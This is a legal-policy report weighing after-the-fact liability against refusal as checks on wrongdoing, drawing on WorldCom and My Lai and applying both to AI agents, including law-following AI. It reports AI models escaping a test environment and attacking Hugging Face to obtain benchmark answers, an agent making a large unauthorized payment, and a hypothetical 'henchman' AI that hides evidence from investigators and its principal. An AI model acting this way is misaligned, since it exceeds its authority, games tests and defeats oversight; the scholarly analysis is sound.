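# Legal liability after the fact and refusal in the moment as checks on wrongdoing

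## What the two checks are and how each works

Companies, governments and armies act through people, and two checks restrain those people from doing wrong on the organization's behalf. Courts can hold wrongdoers liable afterwards, by punishing them or making them pay damages. The people needed to carry out the wrong can also refuse to take part. In the 2020s legal scholars began to ask what would happen to both checks if AI systems replaced employees, officials and soldiers.

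In this report, the principal is the person or body that gives the orders and for whose benefit others act. A member is anyone who carries out the organization's work, whether an accountant, a tax official or an infantryman. Liability means having to answer in court after the act. Refusal means declining, delaying or obstructing an order before the act is done.

### One false entry, followed twice

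WorldCom, an American telephone company, paid other companies to use their lines and set money aside for bills that had not yet arrived. An accountant may release some of that money when the bills turn out smaller than expected, which lowers reported costs and raises reported profit. In 2000 David Myers, WorldCom's controller, asked David Schneeman, the acting finance chief of a subsidiary called UUNET, to release $50 million. According to *Report of Investigation*, an inquiry for WorldCom's board (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), Schneeman asked for the reasoning, but Myers gave none and told him to book the entry. Schneeman refused, and refused again when Myers threatened to fly to Washington and book it himself.

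Betty Vinson, an accountant at headquarters, then made the entry in the corporate accounts, one level above UUNET's books. The entry still reduced WorldCom's reported costs by $50 million.

That October, Vinson's superiors asked for more, this time a transfer of $828 million. According to the business publication CFO, she and her colleague Troy Normand objected that this was not good accounting, but then made the transfer. On the day WorldCom published the results, she told her boss that she planned to resign. She changed her mind because she earned more than her husband, the family depended on her insurance, and she was anxious about looking for work in middle age. Over six quarters she helped falsify at least $3.7 billion in profits.

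She pleaded guilty to conspiracy and securities fraud in October 2002. In August 2005 a judge sentenced her to five months in prison followed by five months of house arrest, according to CBS News' *WorldCom Accountant Gets Jail Time*. Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive, had received 25 years the month before, Fox News' *Ex-WorldCom Accountant Vinson Gets 5 Months* reported. Her sentence came almost five years after the October transfer. By then WorldCom had gone into bankruptcy and written down its assets by about $80 billion.

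Schneeman refused in time but did not stop the entry. The court's judgment on Vinson was effective, but it came long after the damage.

### What each check does to a planned wrong

Liability takes several legal forms, and one act can lead to more than one of them. Vinson and Normand pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and on the same day the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, sued them in a civil action over the same conduct (SEC, *Betty L. Vinson and Troy M. Normand*). Civil liability can mean damages paid to the injured person or a penalty paid to the state. Vicarious liability holds a principal responsible for a wrong that someone else committed while acting for it, even if the principal took care. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law on people who act for others,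 employers are liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence or fraud) that employees commit within the scope of their employment. That scope covers assigned work and conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

All of these forms work by influencing the decision to do wrong. Someone considering a fraud faces an expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to bear it. Legislatures can raise it with heavier sentences, and investigators can raise it by catching more people. A wrongdoer can lower it by hiding the act. Beresford and colleagues report that Scott Sullivan, WorldCom's finance chief, made comments suggesting that he meant to fold the inflated assets into a large restructuring charge later in 2002. That would have removed the false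 figures from the books under another name.

Refusal lowers the chance that a wrongful act succeeds. It can therefore restrain someone giving orders whom no court can reach, or who does not care about punishment, if the act requires other people's help. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article on the legal duties of AI systems, gives the extreme case of an elected leader who wants to become a dictator. The leader needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. The article treats this dependence on an imperfectly loyal workforce as a significant safeguard against tyranny.

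Open refusal like Schneeman's is probably the rarest form, because the person refusing has the most to lose. Members more often stall, ask for reasons or give part of what the principal wants. When headquarters asked Charles Wasserott, who ran WorldCom's domestic line-cost accounts, for $60 million in January 2000, he offered $10 million and later remarked that perhaps his group had got off easy. Steven Brabbs, who worked on the international accounts, asked for either a justification or a reversing entry. CNN Money (2002) reported that he refused a similar entry the next quarter, and that his superiors then ordered him to make it. An in-house lawyer can object that a plan is illegal. Finally, a member can resign, and under the Restatement an agent ends his or her authority simply by telling the principal.

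How much refusal lowers the chance of success depends on how easily the principal can find someone else to do the task. At WorldCom this was very easy. Dolores DiCicco, a finance vice-president in the wireless division, refused several times to book a $150 million entry, once to Sullivan himself, and told her staff to accept no orders to book it. A manager in another department then booked it. He later told investigators that he did not remember doing so, and that requests for large round sums were not unusual. Wasserott's refusal had more effect. At the end of 2000, he turned down a request for a further $60 to $70 million and took the matter to two senior executives, who agreed with him. Headquarters stopped asking his group, but in the following quarter it began recording ordinary running costs as investments, which did not need his consent.

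Beresford and colleagues concluded that, even with that method, Sullivan depended on the acquiescence of a significant number of employees in several departments, because each false entry forced changes to databases and reports elsewhere. A handful refused, and no one took effective action until the spring of 2002. I think the safer conclusion is that scattered refusals are a weak check when a willing colleague can do the work instead. The WorldCom evidence cannot show what would have happened if a whole department had refused.

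### The law on unlawful orders

Two legal rules connect the checks, and the first limits the duty to obey. Under the Restatement, an agent's duty covers only the principal's "lawful instructions". *Law-Following AI* adds that an agent need not comply with an instruction that would expose the agent to criminal, civil or administrative sanctions, and that no court will enforce a contract to perform an unlawful act. Schneeman therefore had no duty to make a false entry for WorldCom.

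Under the second rule, an employee who breaks the law on instructions remains personally liable. James Comey, the federal prosecutor in charge of Vinson's case, told an audience of Wall Street executives that "just following orders" did not excuse lawbreaking. Neither rule protected Vinson's salary. CFO reported that she testified she expected to lose her job if she did not make the entries.

Soldiers are in a harder position, because disobedience can itself be a crime. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a handbook for American military lawyers, collects the rules. A soldier who willfully disobeys a superior officer's lawful command in time of war can face the death penalty. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defense, but loses it if the soldier knew the order was unlawful or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.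 A military lawyer's objection can therefore remove the defense, because a soldier who is told that an order is unlawful, and believes it, can no longer plead ignorance.

The leading American case arose from the My Lai massacre of March 1968, in which American troops killed unarmed Vietnamese villagers. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering 22 people. Calley said his captain had ordered the killings, which the captain denied. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the test of ordinary understanding was too strict, and that a soldier should be guilty only if the illegality would be plain to "the commonest understanding". The United States Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in *United States v William L. Calley, Jr* (1973). Judge Quinn thought the choice of test could not have mattered, since anyone would recognize an order to kill infants and unresisting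 civilians as illegal. Chief Judge Darden dissented, reasoning that armies train soldiers to obey and that it is unfair to punish the least able for failing to see what a hypothetical reasonable soldier would have seen. He wanted the prosecution to prove that almost every member of the armed forces would have recognized the illegality at once.

International law uses the phrase "manifestly unlawful" for much the same idea. It appears in Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* quotes the article in full. An order excuses the person who obeyed it only if that person was legally obliged to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. Judges have had little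 occasion to work out the rest of the rule. The court first considered the defense in its judgment against Al Hassan, which gave it three of 822 pages, according to the Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium*.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires soldiers to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, but does not require them to screen orders for questionable points of legality. They may presume that an order is lawful unless they specifically know otherwise. If an order is unlawful but not obviously so, a soldier who does not know it is unlawful has no duty to refuse and faces no punishment for obeying. Any remaining restraint comes from the liability of the person who gave the order.

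### How each check feeds the other

Fear of punishment is one reason members refuse. After the October 2000 transfer, Normand told Sullivan that he was worried about being held liable. Sullivan replied that nothing they had done was illegal and that he would take all responsibility. His promise could not bind a prosecutor, and Normand was later convicted and sentenced to three years' probation. But it helped persuade two accountants who had been about to leave to stay. A principal who convinces members that they are safe removes part of their reason to refuse, regardless of their actual legal liability.

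It is uncertain how strong that reason is. *Law-Following AI* quotes a description of the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates as "a very powerful check" on officials in the executive branch. The case of the accountants at WorldCom only modestly supports that view. By CFO's account, Vinson had hardly begun to consider the consequences when she made the first transfer of 2001. Dismissal was close and nearly certain, unlike a trial, and the board's investigators heard far more about fear of being fired than about fear of prison.

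Refusals can also provide evidence for establishing liability later. At My Lai, Robert Maples would not give Calley his machine gun, and James Dursi would not fire. Their refusals did not save the people in the ditch, because Calley and another soldier, Paul Meadlo, went on shooting. But Maples and Dursi later testified at Calley's trial, where Maples told the court, "I refused," according to the transcript reproduced by Famous Trials. Refusals at WorldCom also left evidence that investigators could use, in Schneeman's exchange with Myers and a memo by Brabbs.

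Members who obeyed can be equally useful witnesses. Meadlo had fired on Calley's orders, and the appeal court singled out his testimony when it found the evidence sufficient. Vinson, Normand and their boss, Buford Yates, agreed in the spring of 2002 to make no more false entries. In June, after internal auditors had begun to question them, they told their story to federal officials in a hotel room in Jackson, Mississippi. Vinson and Normand later testified against Ebbers. They feared punishment and had hoped for leniency.

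Liability can also keep people quiet. Ebbers and Sullivan invoked their right against self-incrimination before Congress, and the board's investigators could not interview either of them. Vinson confessed and cooperated but still spent five months in prison, which may discourage other accountants from coming forward.

### When the member is an AI

An AI member is an AI system that does the work of an employee, official or soldier. *Law-Following AI 4* (Cullen 2022) compares the legal position of AI members with that of human agents. When a human agent causes harm for a principal's benefit, the law can hold the agent directly liable and the principal vicariously liable. An AI system is not a legal person, so the law cannot hold it liable. Liability can fall only on the principal or another party, such as the developer, and scholars still dispute how far existing doctrines reach them.

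Refusal may disappear too. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a Lawfare essay by a group of legal scholars, lists the reasons officials sometimes resist a president: the law protects them from being fired for refusing to break it, a later administration might prosecute them, and they have their own moral and political commitments. The scholars argue that none of these reasons applies to AI systems by default, and that developers will optimize such systems for obedience unless the law requires something else. They also expect that the systems will not blow the whistle. Developers can change the default by building law-following AI, which serves its principal only within the law.

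Without such a design, the principal may get what *Law-Following AI* calls an AI henchman, a loyal system that obeys the law only when obedience serves the principal. If courts make the principal pay for the henchman's wrongs, the henchman has a reason to avoid those that investigators could easily detect and trace. But it does not face prison itself, so it has no reason to trade evidence for a plea bargain, and its memory may be erasable.

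If such a system had held Vinson's job, Sullivan would have had no one to talk out of resigning. To make the case against Ebbers, the prosecutor would have had to rely on surviving records or on another person who saw what happened. Heavier or more certain liability for the people who direct AI might make up for the refusals that an organization loses when it replaces its human members, but replacing them also removes witnesses, which makes a court less likely to hear of the wrong.

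## The case for holding the people who direct AI liable

One answer to the loss of refusals is to let AI members obey and make the people who direct them pay for any harm. Most of the scholars who favor this answer work on tort law, the law of civil wrongs. They write mainly about accidents, defamation and copyright, but their reasoning also applies to an executive who orders a fraud.

### Why the principal should pay

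*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) compares the legal position of an AI system to that of an animal. Both are property, and someone injured by a dog sues its owner. The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin want courts to look for the people behind the system. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they compare AI programs to "agents that lack intentions but that create risks of harm to people". They argue that whoever uses, designs or offers such a program should meet an objective standard, usually reasonable care, and that replacing a human agent with an AI should not lower that standard. For example, a company that uses AI to manage clients' money would owe them the same duty as a human trustee.

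Liability then gives the principal a reason to prevent harm. Suppose an AI member has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100. A principal who must pay for the loss expects to pay 10 on average, so it is worth spending up to 10 on a safeguard that removes the risk, or up to 5 on one that halves it. A principal who expects to escape payment half the time, or who could not afford the damages, will spend less.

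Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that the principal is the only party the law can usefully put pressure on. The AI has no money to lose, and its victims can do little to protect themselves, but the principal can train and monitor the system, insure against accidents and decide how much to use it. Lior favors strict liability, under which the principal pays even if it took reasonable care. A negligence rule makes only the careless pay, she argues, so it does little to limit how much of a risky activity people undertake. For example, a company might have 1,000 AI agents, each of which earns it 2 a year and, despite every reasonable precaution, causes 3 in harm to outsiders. The company would keep them all running under a negligence rule, because it would pay nothing for the harm, but would switch them off under strict liability, because it would lose 1 on each.

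A court also knows more than a member deciding on the spot. Schneeman had to judge the WorldCom entry without knowing the reasons for it, whereas investigators later had ledgers, memos and witnesses. With AI, the record could be even better. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, wants courts to rely on the system's log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions, the system's actions and any approvals. An AI member that refuses on partial information will sometimes block lawful work, and every copy of it may make the same mistake. But the court gets its better information only after the harm, so this advantage matters most when money can repair the damage.

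Finally, relying on liability alone keeps people in command, because the principal makes the decision and answers for it. Lior describes AI systems as instruments that people create for their own benefit. If those instruments could refuse orders on legal grounds, the developers who trained them would have a say in which orders a company or government could carry out.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that AI policy should be built around liability. He was replying to three scholars who wanted tort law to fill gaps until regulators acted. He argues that liability "directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI", which is that companies training and deploying the most capable systems impose risks on everyone else.

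### The Roman model

Slaves handled much of Rome's trade although they were not legal persons. A master could give a slave a fund to manage, called a *peculium*, and Mukherjee and Chang describe two claims that a merchant could bring against the master. If the slave had acted on the master's direct orders, the merchant used the *actio quod iussu*, and the master owed the whole debt. If the slave had been managing the fund, the merchant used the *actio de peculio*, and the master owed no more than the fund was worth. For example, a merchant who sold grain on credit for 5,000 sesterces to a slave with a fund of 1,000 could recover the full price if the master had ordered the purchase, but otherwise only 1,000.

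Lior discusses the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo's proposal to adapt the fund to robots. Owners would risk a limited amount, and people who dealt with the robots could claim against it. She rejects the proposal because agency law achieves the same result without a comparison to slavery that much of the public would find offensive. The cap is also a poor model for deterrence, since a master who can lose only 1,000 has little reason to prevent a loss of 5,000. The rule on direct orders comes closer to what the defenders of liability want, but it covered commercial dealings, so it offers little guidance on injuries to strangers.

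Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on why it may be unclear whom to sue when an AI agent causes harm. For two thousand years, she argues, non-human legal persons such as corporations and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. She concludes that legal personhood for AI is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real problem is enforcement.

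### What a claimant has to prove

To establish vicarious liability, the claimant must show that the principal and agent had the right kind of relationship and that the harmful act was connected to it. For a human employee, courts ask whether the act fell within the scope of employment. Lior thinks an AI agent can never act outside that scope because it has no purposes of its own.

Events in mid-July 2026 tested that claim. Two OpenAI models undergoing testing left their confined environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to New Vision's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). OpenAI had not anticipated this. But Porcaro (2026) notes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that the data the models reportedly took were answers to a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability. A court could reasonably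 decide that the models were still pursuing an assigned task by forbidden means, which would support Lior's view.

A second difficulty is that vicarious liability normally passes on to the principal a liability that the agent already has, and an AI has none. Lior answers that the claimant need not identify anyone else as the wrongdoer, because the principal is primarily liable. This does not disadvantage the injured person, but it may matter to the principal, who, according to Lior, can insure against vicarious liability but not against primary liability for an agent's acts.

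In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) proposes that a company "employs" an algorithm if the company has substantial control over the algorithm and gains substantial benefits from it. The company should then be liable as if the algorithm were a human employee. Both prosecutors and private claimants could use this rule. In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) sets out criteria that any model of such liability should meet and finds that most available models fail them. Other critics have argued since 2022 that AI designed to obey the law would do more good than vicarious liability.

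To win a claim of negligent supervision, the claimant must show that the principal failed to take reasonable care in training or supervising the system, and that this failure caused a foreseeable harm. Ayres and Balkin would apply similar standards to people who design a system and to companies that host one for others to use. The claimant does not have to show that the AI was anyone's agent. The usual defense is that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, rejects the idea that a developer should escape liability because the path to the harm was novel or obscure. Yao accepts that harmful failures are foreseeable as a class, but points out that this does not settle how to divide the blame between user and developer.

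American product liability law holds makers responsible for defects in manufacture, design and warnings. For design, Ayres and Balkin favor the risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. They would also hold designers responsible for foreseeable misuse, and they note that OpenAI already programs ChatGPT to turn down requests meant to defame someone. If courts took the same view of fraud, a developer could face claims for selling an AI accountant that would record any entry it was told to. Developers would then have a reason to build in some refusals.

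Under the American Law Institute's older restatement of tort law, as Yao summarizes it, a person can be liable for acting with another under a common design, or shared plan. So can someone who knowingly gives substantial help to another person's breach of duty, or who substantially assists a wrongful result while breaching a duty of their own. The rule suits two executives who plan a fraud together and have an AI carry it out. It is less useful against an executive who acts alone with an AI, because the AI has no legal duty to breach. Yao uses the rule to show that courts already know how to divide responsibility for shared plans, but does not treat AI as a partner in the full legal sense.

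Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities using the examples of dynamite and a neighbor's pet tiger. If flying rubble hits a passer-by, the person who set off the blast pays, however careful they were. The claimant must show that the activity is uncommon, that it creates large risks even when people take care, and that it caused the injury. Weil would extend the rule to the development of the most capable AI, and Porcaro argued for the same step after the Hugging Face attack. Claimants would then not have to prove what a careful AI company would have done.

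**Punitive damages** are payments beyond the victim's loss, which American courts generally reserve for malicious or reckless conduct. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using them to deter disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Suppose a bad practice creates a 10% chance of an accident costing 20 and a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing 1,000. The expected harm is 2 from the accident and 10 from the catastrophe, or 12 in total. If no court could collect after the catastrophe, the developer would expect to pay only 2. Adding 100 in punitive damages to the smaller accident raises the expected payment to 12, a 10% chance of paying 120. The developer would then save money by buying a safeguard that costs 8 and removes both risks.

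Weil warns that a company might respond by preventing the small accidents, which serve as warnings, while leaving the catastrophic risk alone. He would therefore allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger one. Courts would still have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and a planned seizure of power might produce no smaller accident for which a court could award damages.

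Weil does not claim that American law already works this way. In his summary of the argument, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he names the need to prove negligence as one of current law's two main shortcomings. By February 2026 he was also calling for compulsory insurance, with requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

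### The law in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The act therefore does not make anyone automatically liable, and a claimant must still establish liability by one of the routes above.

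The bill was a precaution, as the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for the vote, found no defendant who had won with this defense. It described a failed attempt in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". In February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. Business groups opposed the California bill because they feared it would keep out relevant evidence about how an AI system had behaved. A September 2025 amendment clarified what defendants could still present.

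The European Union has focused on products. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Pliauskaite (2024) explains in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* that these include stand-alone software, software sold as a service and AI systems. The directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024). An injured person does not have to prove fault, but a defect must have caused the damage. Januschewsky (2026) writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a missing security update can count as a defect if the manufacturer still controls the software.

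Member states have to write the directive into national law, and Januschewsky reported on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people but not for lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Investors deceived by an AI accountant would need a different legal basis for their claim.

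A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted them to cover testing and development, the stage at which OpenAI's models had escaped. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, although parts of it are not yet in force. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member, argued for a new attempt to fill the same gap.

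The Hugging Face attack has reached the courts. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that by the end of September OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and its rival Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, finds the case encouraging because there was a company to hold responsible, but adds that corporate liability does not cover agents that have no owner.

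### Whether the doctrines fit AI agents

Critics object that these rules assume a person made the harmful decision. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system launches other AI agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The copyright owner cannot sue the AI. The user neither did the copying nor knew about it, so claims for direct and contributory infringement are both hard to win. Vicarious liability fails if the user had no ability to supervise the agents. The developer can argue that the system has many lawful uses. Both the user and the developer have a defense because the AI chose how to do the work.

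Ayres and Balkin reply that the law often judges people without knowing what they were thinking. Courts require proof of a guilty state of mind partly to protect human liberty, for example to keep the fear of lawsuits from silencing speakers. An AI program has no such liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin argue that courts should presume it intends the foreseeable results of its actions, and ask whether the people behind it took reasonable steps to reduce the risk. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) likewise propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional without making the AI a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang propose using a system's observable goals, predictions and safety features as evidence of the human choices that shaped it.

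Yao applies existing doctrines to an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Yao would have the court check the log for Heyneman's goal and the steps that led from it to the sponsorship, then ask whether the agent had permission and whether it sought confirmation before taking such a risk. Heyneman chose the goal but not the means, so he resembles a client who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Responsibility would shift towards whoever built or deployed an agent that could make large commitments without asking. If an agent abandoned its assigned goal altogether, Yao would release the user from liability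 and hold the developer strictly liable.

That result seems fair to Heyneman, who did not want the sponsorship, but it would be less satisfactory for an executive who prefers not to know. Suppose Sullivan had told an AI accountant to keep WorldCom's reported costs below a certain share of revenue and had never asked how. Like Heyneman, he would have chosen the goal and left the means to the machine. Yao would hold it against users if they had knowingly granted broad powers, but under the comparison with a contractor, users still benefit from giving vague orders. Diamantis (2019) offers a better reply to this case, which is to treat a company that uses algorithms in place of employees as having the same state of mind as a company that behaves the same way through employees. The company would then gain no legal advantage from automating the work.

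The difficulty is greatest in criminal law, where prosecutors usually have to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. Mukherjee and Chang report that after an Uber self-driving test vehicle was involved in a fatal incident in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Direct orders are easier to prosecute. Under the innocent-agent doctrine, a person who commits a crime through someone who is not culpable is as guilty as if they had acted alone, and an AI fits the role of innocent agent well. The doctrines therefore work better against a principal who orders a fraud than against one who only sets a target. California's ban on the autonomy defense does not help prosecutors in the second case, because it applies only to civil claims.

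## The case for AI that declines unlawful orders

If an AI accountant declines to commit a fraud, prosecutors do not later have to prove what an executive knew about it. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter want developers to build AI that declines unlawful orders. Their article *Law-Following AI* (Fordham Law Review, 2025) argues that the law should place duties directly on AI agents and that, in high-stakes work and above all in government, it should require developers to build agents that obey those duties.

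### Duties without rights

At present an AI cannot break the law, because only persons have legal duties. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares saying that AIs should follow the law to saying that cows or rocks should. It proposes a new category, the "legal actor", which has duties but need not have rights. The law already does the reverse for young children and people in comas, protecting them while imposing few or no duties on them.

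According to *Law-Following AI*, an AI agent can read a statute, work out whether an action would violate it, and change course. An ordinary knife can do none of this, so the law blames the stabber. But the article argues that it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it were able to, and if it could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder.

Earlier legal scholars doubted anyone could build such a system because they assumed programmers would have to translate each law into code, but language models can read laws as ordinary text. The article cites tests in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time but recalled them correctly only 59.2% of the time. Models have improved greatly since, and an agent can look up a rule instead of relying on memory.

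Many crimes also require intent or knowledge, and philosophers dispute whether an AI can have either. The article suggests several ways around the dispute, such as inferring intent from the principal's instructions or the AI's written reasoning. Lawmakers could also define the AI's duty by conduct alone. An AI that never makes a false statement to obtain someone else's property complies with the law against that kind of fraud, whatever its mental state.

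A simpler option would be to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, thinks this would become harder as AI agents become less like people. A jury would struggle to imagine a human who talks to hundreds of customers at once or hands work to copies of himself. The comparison also fails for any law that applies only to AI, such as a rule that AI agents must identify themselves as machines, since no human could break it. The comparison would still work well enough for a false entry in a ledger, because making one is much the same act for a human or an AI.

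### The bad man and the internal point of view

In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. wrote that anyone who wants to know the law, and nothing else, should look at it as a "bad man" would. The bad man "cares only for the material consequences" that knowing the law lets him predict. *Law-Following AI* compares the AI henchman to the bad man, except that the henchman cares about the consequences for its principal.

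The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described another attitude, the internal point of view. People who take it use a legal rule as a standard for judging their own and others' conduct, whether or not they think the rule is morally right. Holmes's bad man would drive through a red light at three in the morning if he saw no other cars or cameras, but a driver who takes the internal point of view would stop because the rule requires it.

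Nobody knows whether an AI can accept a rule in Hart's sense. The proposal only requires it to behave like someone who does.

The two kinds of AI would usually be hard to tell apart, because they would act differently only when breaking the law offered an advantage. The article gives the example of a drug smuggler who carefully obeys the traffic laws because a speeding ticket could lead the police to the drugs. An AI henchman would likewise keep accurate books in any quarter when false ones wouldn't help.

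Some customers would prefer an AI that follows unlawful orders. Every legal restraint on an AI limits what its principal can get from it, so developers may lose sales by adding one. The article therefore looks to the law to require such restraints, and points to corporations as a precedent. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, courts can dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law, and directors breach their duties if they intentionally make a company do so. But WorldCom was subject to similar rules, and they did not prevent its fraud. Such rules depend on people inside the company who are willing to act on them, and AI members would replace those people.

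### Four arguments against relying on vicarious liability

O'Keefe had already argued, in the 2022 post he signed "Cullen", that vicarious liability would not be enough to keep AI agents within the law, and he gave four reasons.

Liability after the fact may not deter wrongdoing if an AI can help its principal escape detection. An AI henchman that wants to spare its principal a penalty can obey the law, or it can break the law and hide the evidence. Suppose a false entry would earn the principal 10 but bring a penalty of 50 if investigators traced it. With a 40% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 20, so the henchman would not make the entry. If it could reduce the chance to 10%, the expected penalty would fall to 5 and the fraud would be profitable. *Law-Following AI* adds that a henchman might even hide the wrong from its own principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about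 it. The argument is strongest for wrongs that the victim never notices. It is weaker in cases like Air Canada's, where the customer knew what the chatbot had told him and whom to sue.

O'Keefe's second reason was that scholars disagreed about whether existing doctrines made principals liable for what their AI did. This reason has become less persuasive since California barred the autonomy defense and the European Union extended product liability to software. However, an AI still has no liability of its own to pass on to its principal. Lior would avoid this problem by treating the principal as the wrongdoer, whereas O'Keefe proposed in 2025 to give the AI duties so that the ordinary rule could apply. His reform would therefore help people who want to sue the principal as well as people who want the AI to refuse. Uncertainty about liability is a reason for legislatures to clarify the law,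 but it does little to show that refusal would work better.

The third reason is that an AI would face fewer constraints than a human in the same job. Vinson answered personally for WorldCom's false entries, whereas an AI accountant would have only its principal's liability to consider. *Law-Following AI* gives the example of a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by withholding his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages for him. If an AI ran the prison, the prisoner would receive nothing. He could not sue the AI, because it is not a "person" under the relevant statute. He could not sue the state either, because it is immune, and it would have no employee's damages to pay.

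The example shows that replacing a human with an AI can remove a remedy as well as a restraint. But a legislature could restore the remedy without requiring the AI to refuse anything. For example, the article suggests that Congress could let people sue the federal government for harm done by its AI henchmen. Heavier liability for the principal might also restore the restraint, depending on how large the liability would have to be.

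O'Keefe considered his last argument the most decisive. For vicarious liability to influence an AI, the AI must be able to work out whether an action would break the law. An AI that can do this could decline unlawful actions. Also estimating the principal's expected penalty adds a step and gives the AI a reason to hide what it does. In the example of the false entry, reducing the chance of detection from 40% to 10% changed the henchman's decision. The entry was just as unlawful in both cases, so a law-following AI would have declined it each time.

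This is a good answer to a developer who says that following the law is too difficult for an AI but that liability will control its behavior. But it does not cover every kind of liability. Lior wanted strict liability to make companies cut back activities that do more harm than good, even when nobody has broken a rule. A law-following AI would have no reason to stop such an activity, because it is legal, so refusal cannot replace liability for this kind of harm.

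### When the AI cannot tell whether an act is legal

The argument is also less straightforward when the law is unclear. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 30% chance that a court would find a transaction unlawful. A henchman can weigh this figure along with the chance of detection, but a law-following AI needs a rule for how much doubt should make it decline. Declining whenever there was any doubt would block a great deal of lawful business, while declining only when an act was more likely than not to be unlawful would allow acts that had a 30% chance of being crimes.

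No single threshold would suit both a doubtful tax deduction and a doubtful arrest. The AI would have to consider how serious the possible wrong was, which would make its reasoning more like an estimate of liability. Unlike a henchman's, its estimate could leave out the chance of escaping detection. Suppose a transaction would earn the principal 10, has a 30 percent chance of being unlawful, and carries a penalty of 50 if it is. A law-following AI could then calculate an expected penalty of 15, which is more than the gain, and decline. A henchman that expected investigators to discover only one case in ten would calculate an expected penalty of 1.5 and proceed.

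O'Keefe's argument is weaker, but still holds, where the law is unclear. The AI then has to weigh risks, but it gains nothing by hiding. *Law-Following AI* accepts that an agent should sometimes act in ways that may be illegal, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop. The article does not settle how much risk to allow.

### A president who orders a killing

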